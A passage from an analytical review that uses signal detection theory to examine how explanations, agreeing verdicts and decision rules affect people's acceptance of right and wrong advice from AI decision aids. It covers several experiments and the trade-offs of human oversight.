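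The effect of explanations on acceptance of wrong advice is similarly uncertain. The interval runs from a decrease of about four points to an increase of about nine, so the experiment does not show that explanations had no effect.

These values of d′ and c were estimated by pooling all 3,840 decisions. The listings varied considerably in difficulty, which tends to lower a pooled d′, so participants were probably somewhat better at judging advice than the values near 0.3 suggest. The experiment included only 16 different listings with wrong advice. The researchers' model allowed for some listings being harder than others, but it didn't allow for the effect of explanations varying between listings, so its intervals may be too narrow.

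The preregistered analysis nevertheless supported the hypothesis that explanations increase "appropriate reliance", because Mishra and colleagues defined this as making the correct final decision. Correct decisions rose by about 2.9 points because three-quarters of the advice was right, and acceptance rose by 4.7 points for right advice and 2.3 points for wrong advice. The researchers warn against interpreting the gain as better discrimination.

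The explanations gave participants little chance to find a mistake. The model wrote one or two sentences supporting its own verdict. The researchers also prevented it from mentioning any conflict between the photographs and the specifications when it explained the combined verdict, so that participants who saw only this verdict would not learn of the disagreement. Knowing about such a conflict could have made someone doubt the advice.

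#### The effect of separate verdicts

Showing the verdicts from the photographs and specifications had a clearer effect. Acceptance of right advice rose by 4.9 points and acceptance of wrong advice by 6.1 points, both significant changes. Sensitivity (d′) hardly changed, while the response criterion (c) fell by about 0.15. This is close to a pure shift in bias, although the interval for the change in d′ extends about 0.2 in either direction.

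The display affected decisions only when the two verdicts agreed. On those listings, acceptance of correct advice rose from 71% to 80%, and acceptance of wrong advice rose from 62.5% to 75%. When the verdicts disagreed, neither rate changed by more than about half a percentage point, although the researchers had hoped that people would take disagreement as a warning.

In this experiment, the researchers chose the listings so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two verdicts agreed, so agreement was no reason to trust the advice more. Participants couldn't know this, and in ordinary life two matching assessments are often better evidence than one. But both verdicts came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice. In a real system where agreement did predict accuracy, it would be sensible to accept more advice when the verdicts agreed. The experiment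 shows that people respond to agreement even when it doesn't predict accuracy, though they received no feedback that could have taught them to ignore it.

### Trust and shifted responsibility

Explanations might also affect decisions by changing what people think of the aid. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues asked 200 people whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000. Participants could revise their first answer after seeing an AI system's recommendation. About half also saw how much each feature of the car had contributed to the system's estimate. The researchers altered some of the data so that the system was right only 50% of the time.

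The paper concludes that transparency directly reduces adoption of wrong advice but indirectly increases it. People who found the system more transparent also considered it more competent and assigned it more responsibility for the outcome, and both beliefs were associated with adopting more wrong advice. The estimated direct effect was −0.26 and the combined indirect effect was 0.43, giving a total effect of 0.17, the same as the total effect on adopting right advice.

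These are effects of *perceived* transparency, which participants rated in a questionnaire after the task. The researchers randomly assigned the explanations, but not how transparent people found the system. The explanations did make the system seem more transparent, but their correlation was only 0.11 with adopting wrong advice and 0.04 with adopting right advice. In a sample of 200, a correlation has to reach about 0.14 to be statistically significant, so the experiment does not establish that explanations changed either kind of decision.

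Causation could also run the other way, since someone who had often switched to the system's answer might afterwards describe it as competent and agree that the outcome was the system's responsibility. Their agreement about responsibility would then be a fair description of what had happened. The direct effect is also fragile (p = 0.045). Estimating it means comparing people who trusted the system equally but differed in how transparent they found it, and there were few such people because perceived transparency and trust had a correlation of 0.77.

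On average, participants switched from a right answer to wrong advice about once in the 12 tasks and from a wrong answer to right advice 0.6 times. Wrong advice wasn't necessarily more persuasive, because participants may have had more chances to make the first kind of switch. If first answers were right 60% of the time and unrelated to the system's errors, each person would have had an average of 3.6 chances to make the first kind and 2.4 to make the second. The switch rates would then be about 28% and 25%, and d′ would be close to zero.

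People plausibly check less when they feel less responsible, which would be worth testing directly. An experimenter could tell randomly chosen participants that they alone will have to justify the decision, then compare d′ and c with and without explanations.

### Fact-checking with the evidence at hand

A language model's explanation is easier to check if its sources are on the same screen. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, showed 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites, each with a language model's verdict of true or false and its certainty as a percentage. Participants could click to open the two documents behind each verdict. Half the verdicts were right, and participants decided whether to use each one or "do more research".

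One group received only a restatement of the model's verdict and certainty. A second received reasons for the verdict, with quotations from the documents. The third received reasons for the model's certainty or uncertainty, such as a conflict between the two documents. Every explanation supported the model's verdict, even when the verdict was wrong. The d′ and c values in the table are again pooled estimates calculated from the acceptance rates.

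| | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 73% | 36% | 0.98 | −0.12 |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76% | 39% | 0.98 | −0.22 |
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 71% | 32% | 1.03 | −0.05 |

Showing reasons for the verdict seems to have made people slightly more willing to accept it, and showing reasons for the uncertainty seems to have made them slightly less willing, with almost no change in d′. But neither the overall differences in acceptance nor the interaction with correctness was significant. Each person saw only four wrong verdicts, so the margin of error for a difference in F between two groups is at least eight points. Everyone saw the same four, so the results could depend on the particular claims.

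Participants without an explanation opened all the documents 83% of the time, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups given explanations. People apparently let the explanation replace some of the reading, just as participants in Loft and colleagues' vehicle experiment used the calculator less. Sensitivity was not measurably lower with explanations, but the document experiment could easily have missed a modest loss.

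Sensitivity was around 1 in every group, much higher than in the used-car experiment. Access to the documents may partly explain this. But the tasks differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, and "do more research" is an easier choice than committing to the opposite verdict. Every group had the documents, so the experiment can't show how much they helped.

The experiment does show that people will look at evidence if it is close at hand. Nearly two-thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. In earlier experiments with links to outside websites, people followed the links only 10–28% of the time. Before the main experiment, the researchers asked a few people to judge whether the claims were true, and these people concentrated so much on the documents that they ignored the model. The researchers then changed the question and added a five-minute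 limit to make people use the model's advice.

Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), includes this experiment alongside work on how to generate and assess explanations. Sun distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, meaning that it makes sense to readers, from its faithfulness, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, so a fluent one may give people unjustified confidence. Utility is a separate measure of whether an explanation helps people achieve their aim. When that aim is to tell right advice from wrong, d′ is one way to measure utility.

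### Making a check cheaper than the task

Early experiments with machine-learning systems, including Lai and Tan's test of random highlights, had already raised doubts about explanations. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, even explanations written by people made participants more likely to accept advice, whether it was right or wrong. Mishra and colleagues also cite a 2022 meta-analysis in which AI advice improved performance but adding explanations did not improve it further.

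Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that the explanations in such experiments saved people too little effort. In their account, a person can do the task alone, check the advice or simply accept it, and chooses by weighing the effort of each option against its likely reward. They therefore expect an explanation to reduce misuse only if it makes checking the advice much easier than doing the task. In one of Bansal and colleagues' tasks, however, reading an explanation took about as much effort as reading the passage and answering the question.

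To test this account, Vasconcelos and colleagues used mazes, whose difficulty they could vary without changing the explanation. Each maze had four possible exits, only one of which was connected to the start. A simulated aid recommended an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the recommendation, while others also saw the aid's route drawn on the maze. When the advice was wrong, the route went through a wall.

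In the first experiment, with 340 people, the drawn route made no reliable difference in mazes of 10 × 10 or 25 × 25 squares. In mazes of 50 × 50 squares, people who saw the route accepted less wrong advice. Solving a maze that large takes a long time, but checking whether the route crosses a wall is much quicker.

Other participants received the same route as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right", and had to trace each step on the maze themselves. They accepted wrong advice about as often as people who saw no explanation. So the information alone was not enough to help people reject wrong advice. Unlike Lai and Tan's random highlights, the mere presence of an explanation also did not make people more accepting. In an experiment with 114 people, participants accepted less wrong advice when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

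The drawn route probably increased d′. A lower F could also come from participants rejecting more of both right and wrong advice, but because 80% of the advice was right, that would probably have reduced accuracy. In an exploratory analysis, the drawn route instead improved accuracy in the largest mazes. We would need the hit rates to calculate the change in d′.

The researchers also tested whether they could eliminate misuse by colouring the route blue after the point where it crossed a wall. Nobody who saw this version accepted wrong advice, but only 15 people saw it, with three wrong recommendations each. Even if we treat these as 45 independent decisions, the true rate of misuse could be as high as about 6%. More importantly, the blue line works as an error alarm, and there would be no reason to build an aid that detects such an error but still recommends the exit.

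The ordinary drawn route is also unusually easy to check, because any crossing proves that the aid's route fails. There are no harmless errors like those in the vehicle task. The maze experiments therefore show that people will use an explanation to reject wrong advice when the check is quick and conclusive, but they don't measure how often real explanations allow such a check.

### Checkable and persuasive explanations

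More recent experiments give this account some support, although they did not vary the effort needed to check an answer as directly. Mishra and colleagues point to Kim and colleagues' 2025 experiment with language-model answers, in which people relied less on wrong answers in particular when the explanation contained an inconsistency. Noticing that two sentences contradict each other takes little effort because the reader doesn't have to consult another source.

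The account also fits one of the used-car results. Judging whether an explanation of a car's price is sound takes much the same knowledge as judging the price, so the account predicts that explanations won't reduce misuse, and the researchers found no reduction. But it would not have predicted the increase in misuse caused by agreeing verdicts. Those verdicts didn't change how hard the advice was to check. They seem to have made the advice more convincing, an effect the account leaves out unless people treat agreement as a reason to expect fewer errors.

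The table compares what each display offered for checking with the change in F.

| Display | What could reveal a mistake | Change in acceptance of wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for highlighting a ship | Memory of earlier moves | +6 points (not significant) |
| Explanation of a car's price | The reader's own knowledge of cars | +2 points (not significant) |
| Photo and specification verdicts that agree | Nothing in the verdicts | +12.5 points |
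| Reasons for a fact-checking verdict | Two documents, one click away | +4 points (not significant) |
| Reasons for the model's uncertainty | The same documents, with conflicts pointed out | −3 points (not significant) |
| Route drawn on a large maze | A wall on the same screen | Lower |

The two extremes of the table are the most informative. Misuse increased when nothing in the display could reveal a mistake and fell when a mistake was plainly visible. The four results in between are too imprecise to rank. The tasks, participants and reliability of the aids also differed between displays, so the pattern is only suggestive. A better test would use one task and one aid, and give some people an explanation that exposes errors and others an equally polished one that doesn't. If both explanations raised H but only the first lowered F, that would be good evidence that being able to check the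 explanation is what reduces misuse.

Such a test would be harder to build with a language model than with a maze. The line through the maze is the aid's actual route, so a bad route has to cross a wall somewhere. But a language model's explanation may not reflect how the model reached its verdict, so a careful reader could check every sentence and still accept wrong advice. Readers with access to the underlying documents are somewhat protected, because they can compare the verdict itself with the evidence.

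## When a stronger tendency to agree improves decisions

A display that makes people accept more advice, both right and wrong, can still improve their decisions. Whether it does depends on how often the aid is right, how serious each kind of error is, and how well people tell right advice from wrong. A neutral bias (c = 0) is best only in special cases.

### The best cut-off

Suppose an operator has evidence of a certain strength that a recommendation is right. The expected cost of accepting it is proportional to the share of advice that is wrong, times the height of the wrong-advice curve at that strength, times the cost of accepting wrong advice. The expected cost of rejecting it is the matching product for right advice. The operator should accept whenever the first product is smaller, so the best cut-off is the point where the two are equal. This gives the best value of β, the ratio of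 the two curves' heights at the cut-off:

**β = (share wrong × cost of accepting wrong advice) / (share right × cost of rejecting right advice)**

Dividing its natural logarithm by d′ gives the best c:

**best c = ln[(share wrong × cost of accepting wrong advice) / (share right × cost of rejecting right advice)] / d′**

In *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory*, Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024) derive the same rule for any task with two states and two responses. They stress that a cut-off is optimal only for a stated goal, such as accuracy or reward.

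For an aid that is right 75% of the time and an operator with a d′ of 0.84, the best c is ln(0.25/0.75)/0.84, or about −1.31, if accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice are equally bad. If accepting wrong advice is three times as bad, the best c is 0, because 0.25 × 3 equals 0.75 × 1. The table shows the consequences of different cut-offs for this operator over 100 recommendations.

| c | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Cost, both errors equal | Cost, accepting wrong advice three times as bad |
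|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66% | 34% | 33.7 | 50.6 |
| −0.42 | 80% | 50% | 27.5 | 52.5 |
| −0.75 | 88% | 63% | 24.8 | 56.3 |
| −1.31 | 96% | 81% | 23.5 | 64.1 |
| Accepts everything | 100% | 100% | 25.0 | 75.0 |

The second and third rows are the baseline and the "only bias changes" display from the earlier example with 400 recommendations. Switching from the baseline to that display reduces the total harm from errors if both types are equally bad, but increases it if accepting wrong advice is three times as bad as rejecting correct advice. The operator's behaviour is the same under both assumptions, so d′ and c alone aren't enough to judge whether the shift was desirable.

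For the vehicle experiment with the 75% aid, the same formula gives a best c of about −0.61 with the low-transparency display, assuming equal costs and the average d′ of 1.81. People's average was −0.25. With the high-transparency display, the best value was −0.51 and the average was −0.39. People leaned too little towards accepting with both displays, but were closer to the best value when they could see the reasoning. They also accepted no more wrong advice with the high-transparency display than with the low-transparency one, so on these averages the change was an improvement whatever the costs.

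When that aid was labelled "somewhat confident", and so was right 60% of the time, people's c of −0.23 almost matched the best value of −0.22. When the label was "highly confident", the best value was about −1.2 and people reached only −0.53. The second comparison is rough, but Locke and Robinson (2021) note in *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* that people commonly place their cut-off between the neutral point and the best one. In one task they re-analysed, correctly naming a high tone was rewarded four times as much as correctly naming a low one. The best c was −0.4, and the control group averaged −0.13. *Suboptimal but intact integration of Bayesian components during perceptual decision-making in autism* reports another perception experiment, in which people fell further short when the evidence was weaker, which is when the best cut-off is furthest from neutral.

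### What a person adds when sensitivity is low

The best c becomes extreme as d′ approaches zero, because d′ is the divisor in the formula. With a d′ of 0.3, an aid that is right 75% of the time, and equal costs, the best c is about −3.7, and an operator who used it would reject roughly one recommendation in 10,000. In practice, the best policy is to accept every recommendation regardless of the operator's view of the individual case, or to reject every one if wrong advice is common or costly enough to make the best c positive.

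The next table shows how quickly the benefit of a person's judgment shrinks as the aid improves. It treats wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting advice as equally bad, and assumes a d′ of 0.84 except in the last column. That column gives the d′ that someone with a neutral cut-off would need to do as well as someone who accepts all the advice.

| Reliability | Correct if the operator accepts everything | Best c | Correct at the best c | d′ needed at c = 0 |
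|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 66.3% | 0 |
| 60% | 60% | −0.48 | 68.0% | 0.51 |
| 75% | 75% | −1.31 | 76.5% | 1.35 |
| 90% | 90% | −2.62 | 90.0% | 2.56 |

With the 90% aid, even a perfectly placed cut-off gains about three correct decisions in 10,000 over accepting every verdict. People don't place their cut-offs perfectly, so they often do worse than the aid would alone. In Mishra and colleagues' used-car experiment, where d′ was around 0.3, participants judged 62–65% of the listings correctly but would have judged 75% correctly if they had accepted every verdict.

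Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (2013) made an early version of this argument in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* They imagined an aid that is right 70% of the time and a user who is right 60% of the time alone. The user accepts half the advice, whether or not it is right, and solves the remaining problems in the time left with 40% accuracy. The user then gets 55% right overall, worse than either the user or the aid alone. If the user instead accepts 70% of the right advice and 30% of the wrong advice, overall accuracy rises to 66%, still less than the 70% from accepting everything.

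That user has a d′ of about 1.05 and a c of 0, and most of the remaining problem is the cut-off. After rejecting advice, the user has a 40% chance of answering correctly. Rejecting wrong advice therefore raises the chance of a correct answer by 40 percentage points, while rejecting right advice lowers it by 60. The best c is then −1.19, which would bring the user to about 71% correct. A task with many possible answers gives users a further reason to lean towards accepting, because spotting a bad recommendation doesn't supply a good one.

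Lehner and colleagues concluded that people should consider advice case by case only if they can identify the cases where the aid is likely to fail. They thought designers could help people do this, and cited an experiment in which even a basic understanding of how an expert system worked greatly improved performance. They also doubted that a weaker problem solver could judge a stronger one's answers before working on the problem.

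But a person who does work on the problem may have information that the aid lacks. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020) calculates how much a person and an aid, both imperfect, can gain by combining their judgments when the aid answers only yes or no. If each has a sensitivity (d′) of 1, the best combination has a d′ of about 1.3. The gain is largest when their sensitivities are similar, and a person far less sensitive than the aid can contribute little.

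Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tried to measure that contribution. Their score is the share of the uncertainty in a person's choices that remains once we know what the system recommended. It is 0 for someone who always follows the system and 1 for someone whose choices are unrelated to its output. In two laboratory experiments, the scores were close to what the researchers had predicted from an ideal user's behaviour, with one exception. People who were poor at the task relied too little on a system that was much better than they were, and so had more influence on the outcome than they should have had. (A high score is not praise, since someone who accepted advice by tossing a coin would get 1.)

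### Ten datasets on disagreements

Berger and colleagues have the broadest evidence on whether people accept too much advice or too little. Their ten datasets include 1,229 people. In four, doctors judged skin lesions or growths seen during colonoscopy. Three concern online reviews, and the others cover deepfakes, news headlines and the chance that an offender will be rearrested. The AI systems were right on 77% of cases overall.

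The acceptance rates cover only disagreements, which made up about 34 of every 100 cases. People adopted the system's answer in 34% of the 21 cases where it was right and 20% of the 13 where it was wrong. Those averages correspond to a d′ of about 0.43, which means people were poor at telling right advice from wrong, and a c of about 0.63, which means they leaned clearly towards rejecting advice.

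The formula for the best cut-off uses the system's reliability on disagreements, which was 62% (21 of 34), not 77%. If both kinds of error are equally serious, the best c is therefore about −1.1. The table compares people's actual behavior with several alternatives, calculated from the same averages.

| Response to the 34 disagreements | Right answers adopted (of 21) | Wrong answers adopted (of 13) | Correct decisions |
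|---|---|---|---|
| People given the advice | 7.1 | 2.6 | 17.5 |
| Same bias, d′ raised to 1.0 | 9.4 | 1.7 | 20.8 |
| Same d′, best cut-off | 19.1 | 10.6 | 21.5 |
| Always adopt the AI system's answer | 21.0 | 13.0 | 21.0 |
| d′ of 1.0 and best cut-off | 17.6 | 6.4 | 24.2 |

Moving people's cut-off would help slightly more than raising their sensitivity to over twice its original level, but people could get nearly all of that benefit by copying the system. Only making both changes, as in the last row, does clearly better than copying.

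These are averages over very different tasks. In detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI system was right 87% of the time and people alone 51%, so accepting more advice would have helped people a great deal. In judging the sentiment of book reviews, people alone (88%) were slightly more accurate than the system (84%) and their bias was close to neutral, so they had little to gain unless they became much better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice.

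The estimate of people's reluctance may also be too high. In four of the datasets, one group answered alone and another received advice, so Berger and colleagues had to infer acceptance by comparing the two groups. They set the acceptance rate for a case to zero if everyone in the unaided group already agreed with the system, or if the calculation gave an impossible value. This lowers both H and F and makes c look more positive.

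In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* suggests that people are reluctant to follow a decision aid's advice because they want to contribute something, underestimate the aid's accuracy, and trust human judgment more than a machine's. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, describe the same problem with alarm systems, where operators often rely so little on the alarm that operator and alarm together have lower sensitivity than the alarm alone.

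#### Explanations and tiebreakers

Four of the ten datasets included conditions with explanations. These 16 conditions covered another 50,390 decisions by 1,423 people. Berger and colleagues found no clear overall pattern in d′ or c, though one might expect explanations to raise d′ and lower c.

This is weaker evidence against explanations than it sounds, because the 16 conditions have little in common. Seven come from Lai and Tan's experiment with hotel reviews. Three of these showed highlighted words or similar reviews without the system's verdict, so participants had no stated advice to accept or reject. A fourth added only the system's accuracy, and another used random highlights. Eight more conditions come from Bansal and colleagues. The last comes from a skin-cancer experiment in which 116 clinicians judged the same lesions first alone, then with advice, then with advice and explanations.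 Adding explanations did not make the clinicians more accurate than they were with advice alone, even though they had already judged each lesion twice.

Berger and colleagues' own proposal is for a person and an AI system to answer independently. If they disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer breaks the tie, so nobody has to judge advice. The researchers tested this by combining answers that people in the datasets had given without advice. On average, the scheme was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people advice. It was more accurate in all ten datasets, although the 95% interval included zero in four of them. It was also more accurate than advice with explanations in 11 of the 16 conditions, about equal in two and less accurate in three. The scheme would need a second person in 20–49% of cases.

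The tiebreakers sided with the system on 71% of disagreements where it was right and 53% where it was wrong. Treated as acceptance rates, these percentages give a d′ of 0.48 and a c of −0.31. People who received advice had almost the same d′, so the scheme improves accuracy mainly because the tiebreakers side with the system more often. Based on the average figures, the tiebreakers would get about 21 of the 34 disagreements right, the same number as if they always sided with the system.

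### How much is lost through the level of reliance

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* reaches a conclusion that seems to conflict with this. It compares people's results with those of an ideal decision-maker who knows, for each case, whether the person or the AI system is more likely to be right. It then splits the shortfall into two parts:

- **Reliance loss** is the result of following the system too often or too rarely. To find it, the researchers make the ideal decision-maker follow the system in the same share of disagreements as the real person did, and measure how much the result worsens.
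- **Discrimination loss** is the rest of the shortfall, which comes from following the system on the wrong cases.

In Bansal and colleagues' law-school questions, people followed the system more often than the ideal decision-maker would have. But reliance loss was very small, and nearly all the shortfall was discrimination loss. Explanations did not significantly reduce either loss. The researchers suggest that designers help people recognize where the system is likely to fail instead of trying to adjust their overall trust in it.

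Their re-analysis of Lai and Tan's data reached a different result because the system was so much more accurate than the participants. In every condition, participants would have done better by always following its advice, and even the ideal decision-maker gained little from also having the human answers. In a third experiment, on rearrest, people who answered before seeing the advice had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss than those who saw it from the start.

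Reliance loss and discrimination loss resemble c and d′, but they can change differently. At the baseline cut-off, the operator with a d′ of 0.84 and an aid that is right 75% of the time accepts 72.5% of advice and makes the right decision 72.5% of the time. An ideal decision-maker, who always knows whether the advice is right, could accept the same share and be right 97.5% of the time. Reliance loss is therefore 2.5 points and discrimination loss is 25. At the best cut-off, the operator's accuracy rises to 76.5%, but the operator accepts 92% of advice. The ideal decision-maker would be right only 83% of the time at that share, so reliance loss rises to about 17 points even though the operator's decisions are better.

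A small reliance loss means that people accept close to the share of advice that would suit someone with far better discrimination. For people who can't discriminate well, a stronger bias towards the better source may therefore still be the most useful change available.

The ideal decision-maker also sets too high a standard. Most cases in these experiments were unique, so the main analysis in effect gave the ideal decision-maker the correct answers, which inflated the discrimination loss. When the researchers repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together, which sets a more modest standard, discrimination loss was still the larger part of the loss in Bansal and colleagues' data.

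### Rare and catastrophic errors

All the comparisons that favour more agreement treat accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice as equally bad. Consider an aid that is right 99% of the time and an operator with a d′ of 2. With equal weights, the best c is −2.3. Over 10,000 recommendations, the operator would reject about five of the 9,900 right ones and accept 90 of the 100 wrong ones. Now suppose that accepting wrong advice is 1,000 times as harmful as rejecting right advice, because it can destroy an aircraft while a needless rejection wastes a few minutes. The best c becomes 1.16. The operator would accept one or two of the 100 wrong recommendations and reject more than 5,500 right ones. This would be the better policy even though the share of correct decisions would fall from 99% to 44%.

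In-Mind describes early research in which wrong advice often did more harm than right advice did good. In flight simulations, faulty advice led experienced pilots to make dangerous decisions, and in a mammography study, wrong output from a decision aid led radiologists to miss cancers.

Sometimes catching errors is the reason for having a person there at all. According to Gaube and colleagues, we should judge human oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They distinguish three increasingly demanding ways to do this:

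- **Handover:** The person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence.
- **Error detection:** The person identifies inadequate output and decides whether to override it.
- **Synergy:** The person intervenes on errors and leaves good output alone, to the point where the two together outperform either one.

Average accuracy is a reasonable measure of synergy. For error detection, the false-alarm rate F matters more, because an overseer who accepts all advice from an aid that is right 99% of the time will also be right 99% of the time, but will catch none of the aid's errors. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it.

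The conflict appears in real data on Berger and colleagues' tiebreaker scheme. When the AI system was right, the scheme was about 10 percentage points more accurate than giving people advice, but when the system was wrong, it was about 12 points less accurate. The scheme was more accurate overall because the system was usually right. Based on the paper's averages, its advantage would disappear if accepting a wrong answer were roughly two to three times as bad as rejecting a right one.

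Rare errors are also the ones people are most likely to miss. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes the prevalence effect, in which people searching for something rare, such as an abnormal blood cell, become more inclined to say it is absent. Adding more people may not solve the problem, because those who see the same low rate of targets tend to make the same mistakes. When wrong advice is rare, the effect will push people towards accepting advice. This is the right direction if wrongly accepting advice is as harmful as wrongly rejecting it, but the wrong direction if accepting bad advice would be catastrophic.

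A strong tendency to accept the advice is also risky if the aid's reliability can change. Suppose an operator with a d′ of 0.84 uses the best cut-off for an aid that is right 75% of the time. If the aid's reliability fell to 50%, the operator would be right only 57% of the time, compared with 66% at a neutral cut-off. An operator who rarely questions the advice and learns the outcomes late may not notice the drop.

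Where wrong advice is dangerous, an organization can set a limit on F and calculate how much right advice people can still accept. With a limit of 5%, under the equal-variance model, someone with the average d′ from the low-transparency vehicle display could accept 57% of right advice, and someone with the high-transparency average could accept 69%. Better sensitivity helps however the harms of the two kinds of error compare, but to meet the 5% limit people would have to use a much stricter cut-off than they did in the experiment.
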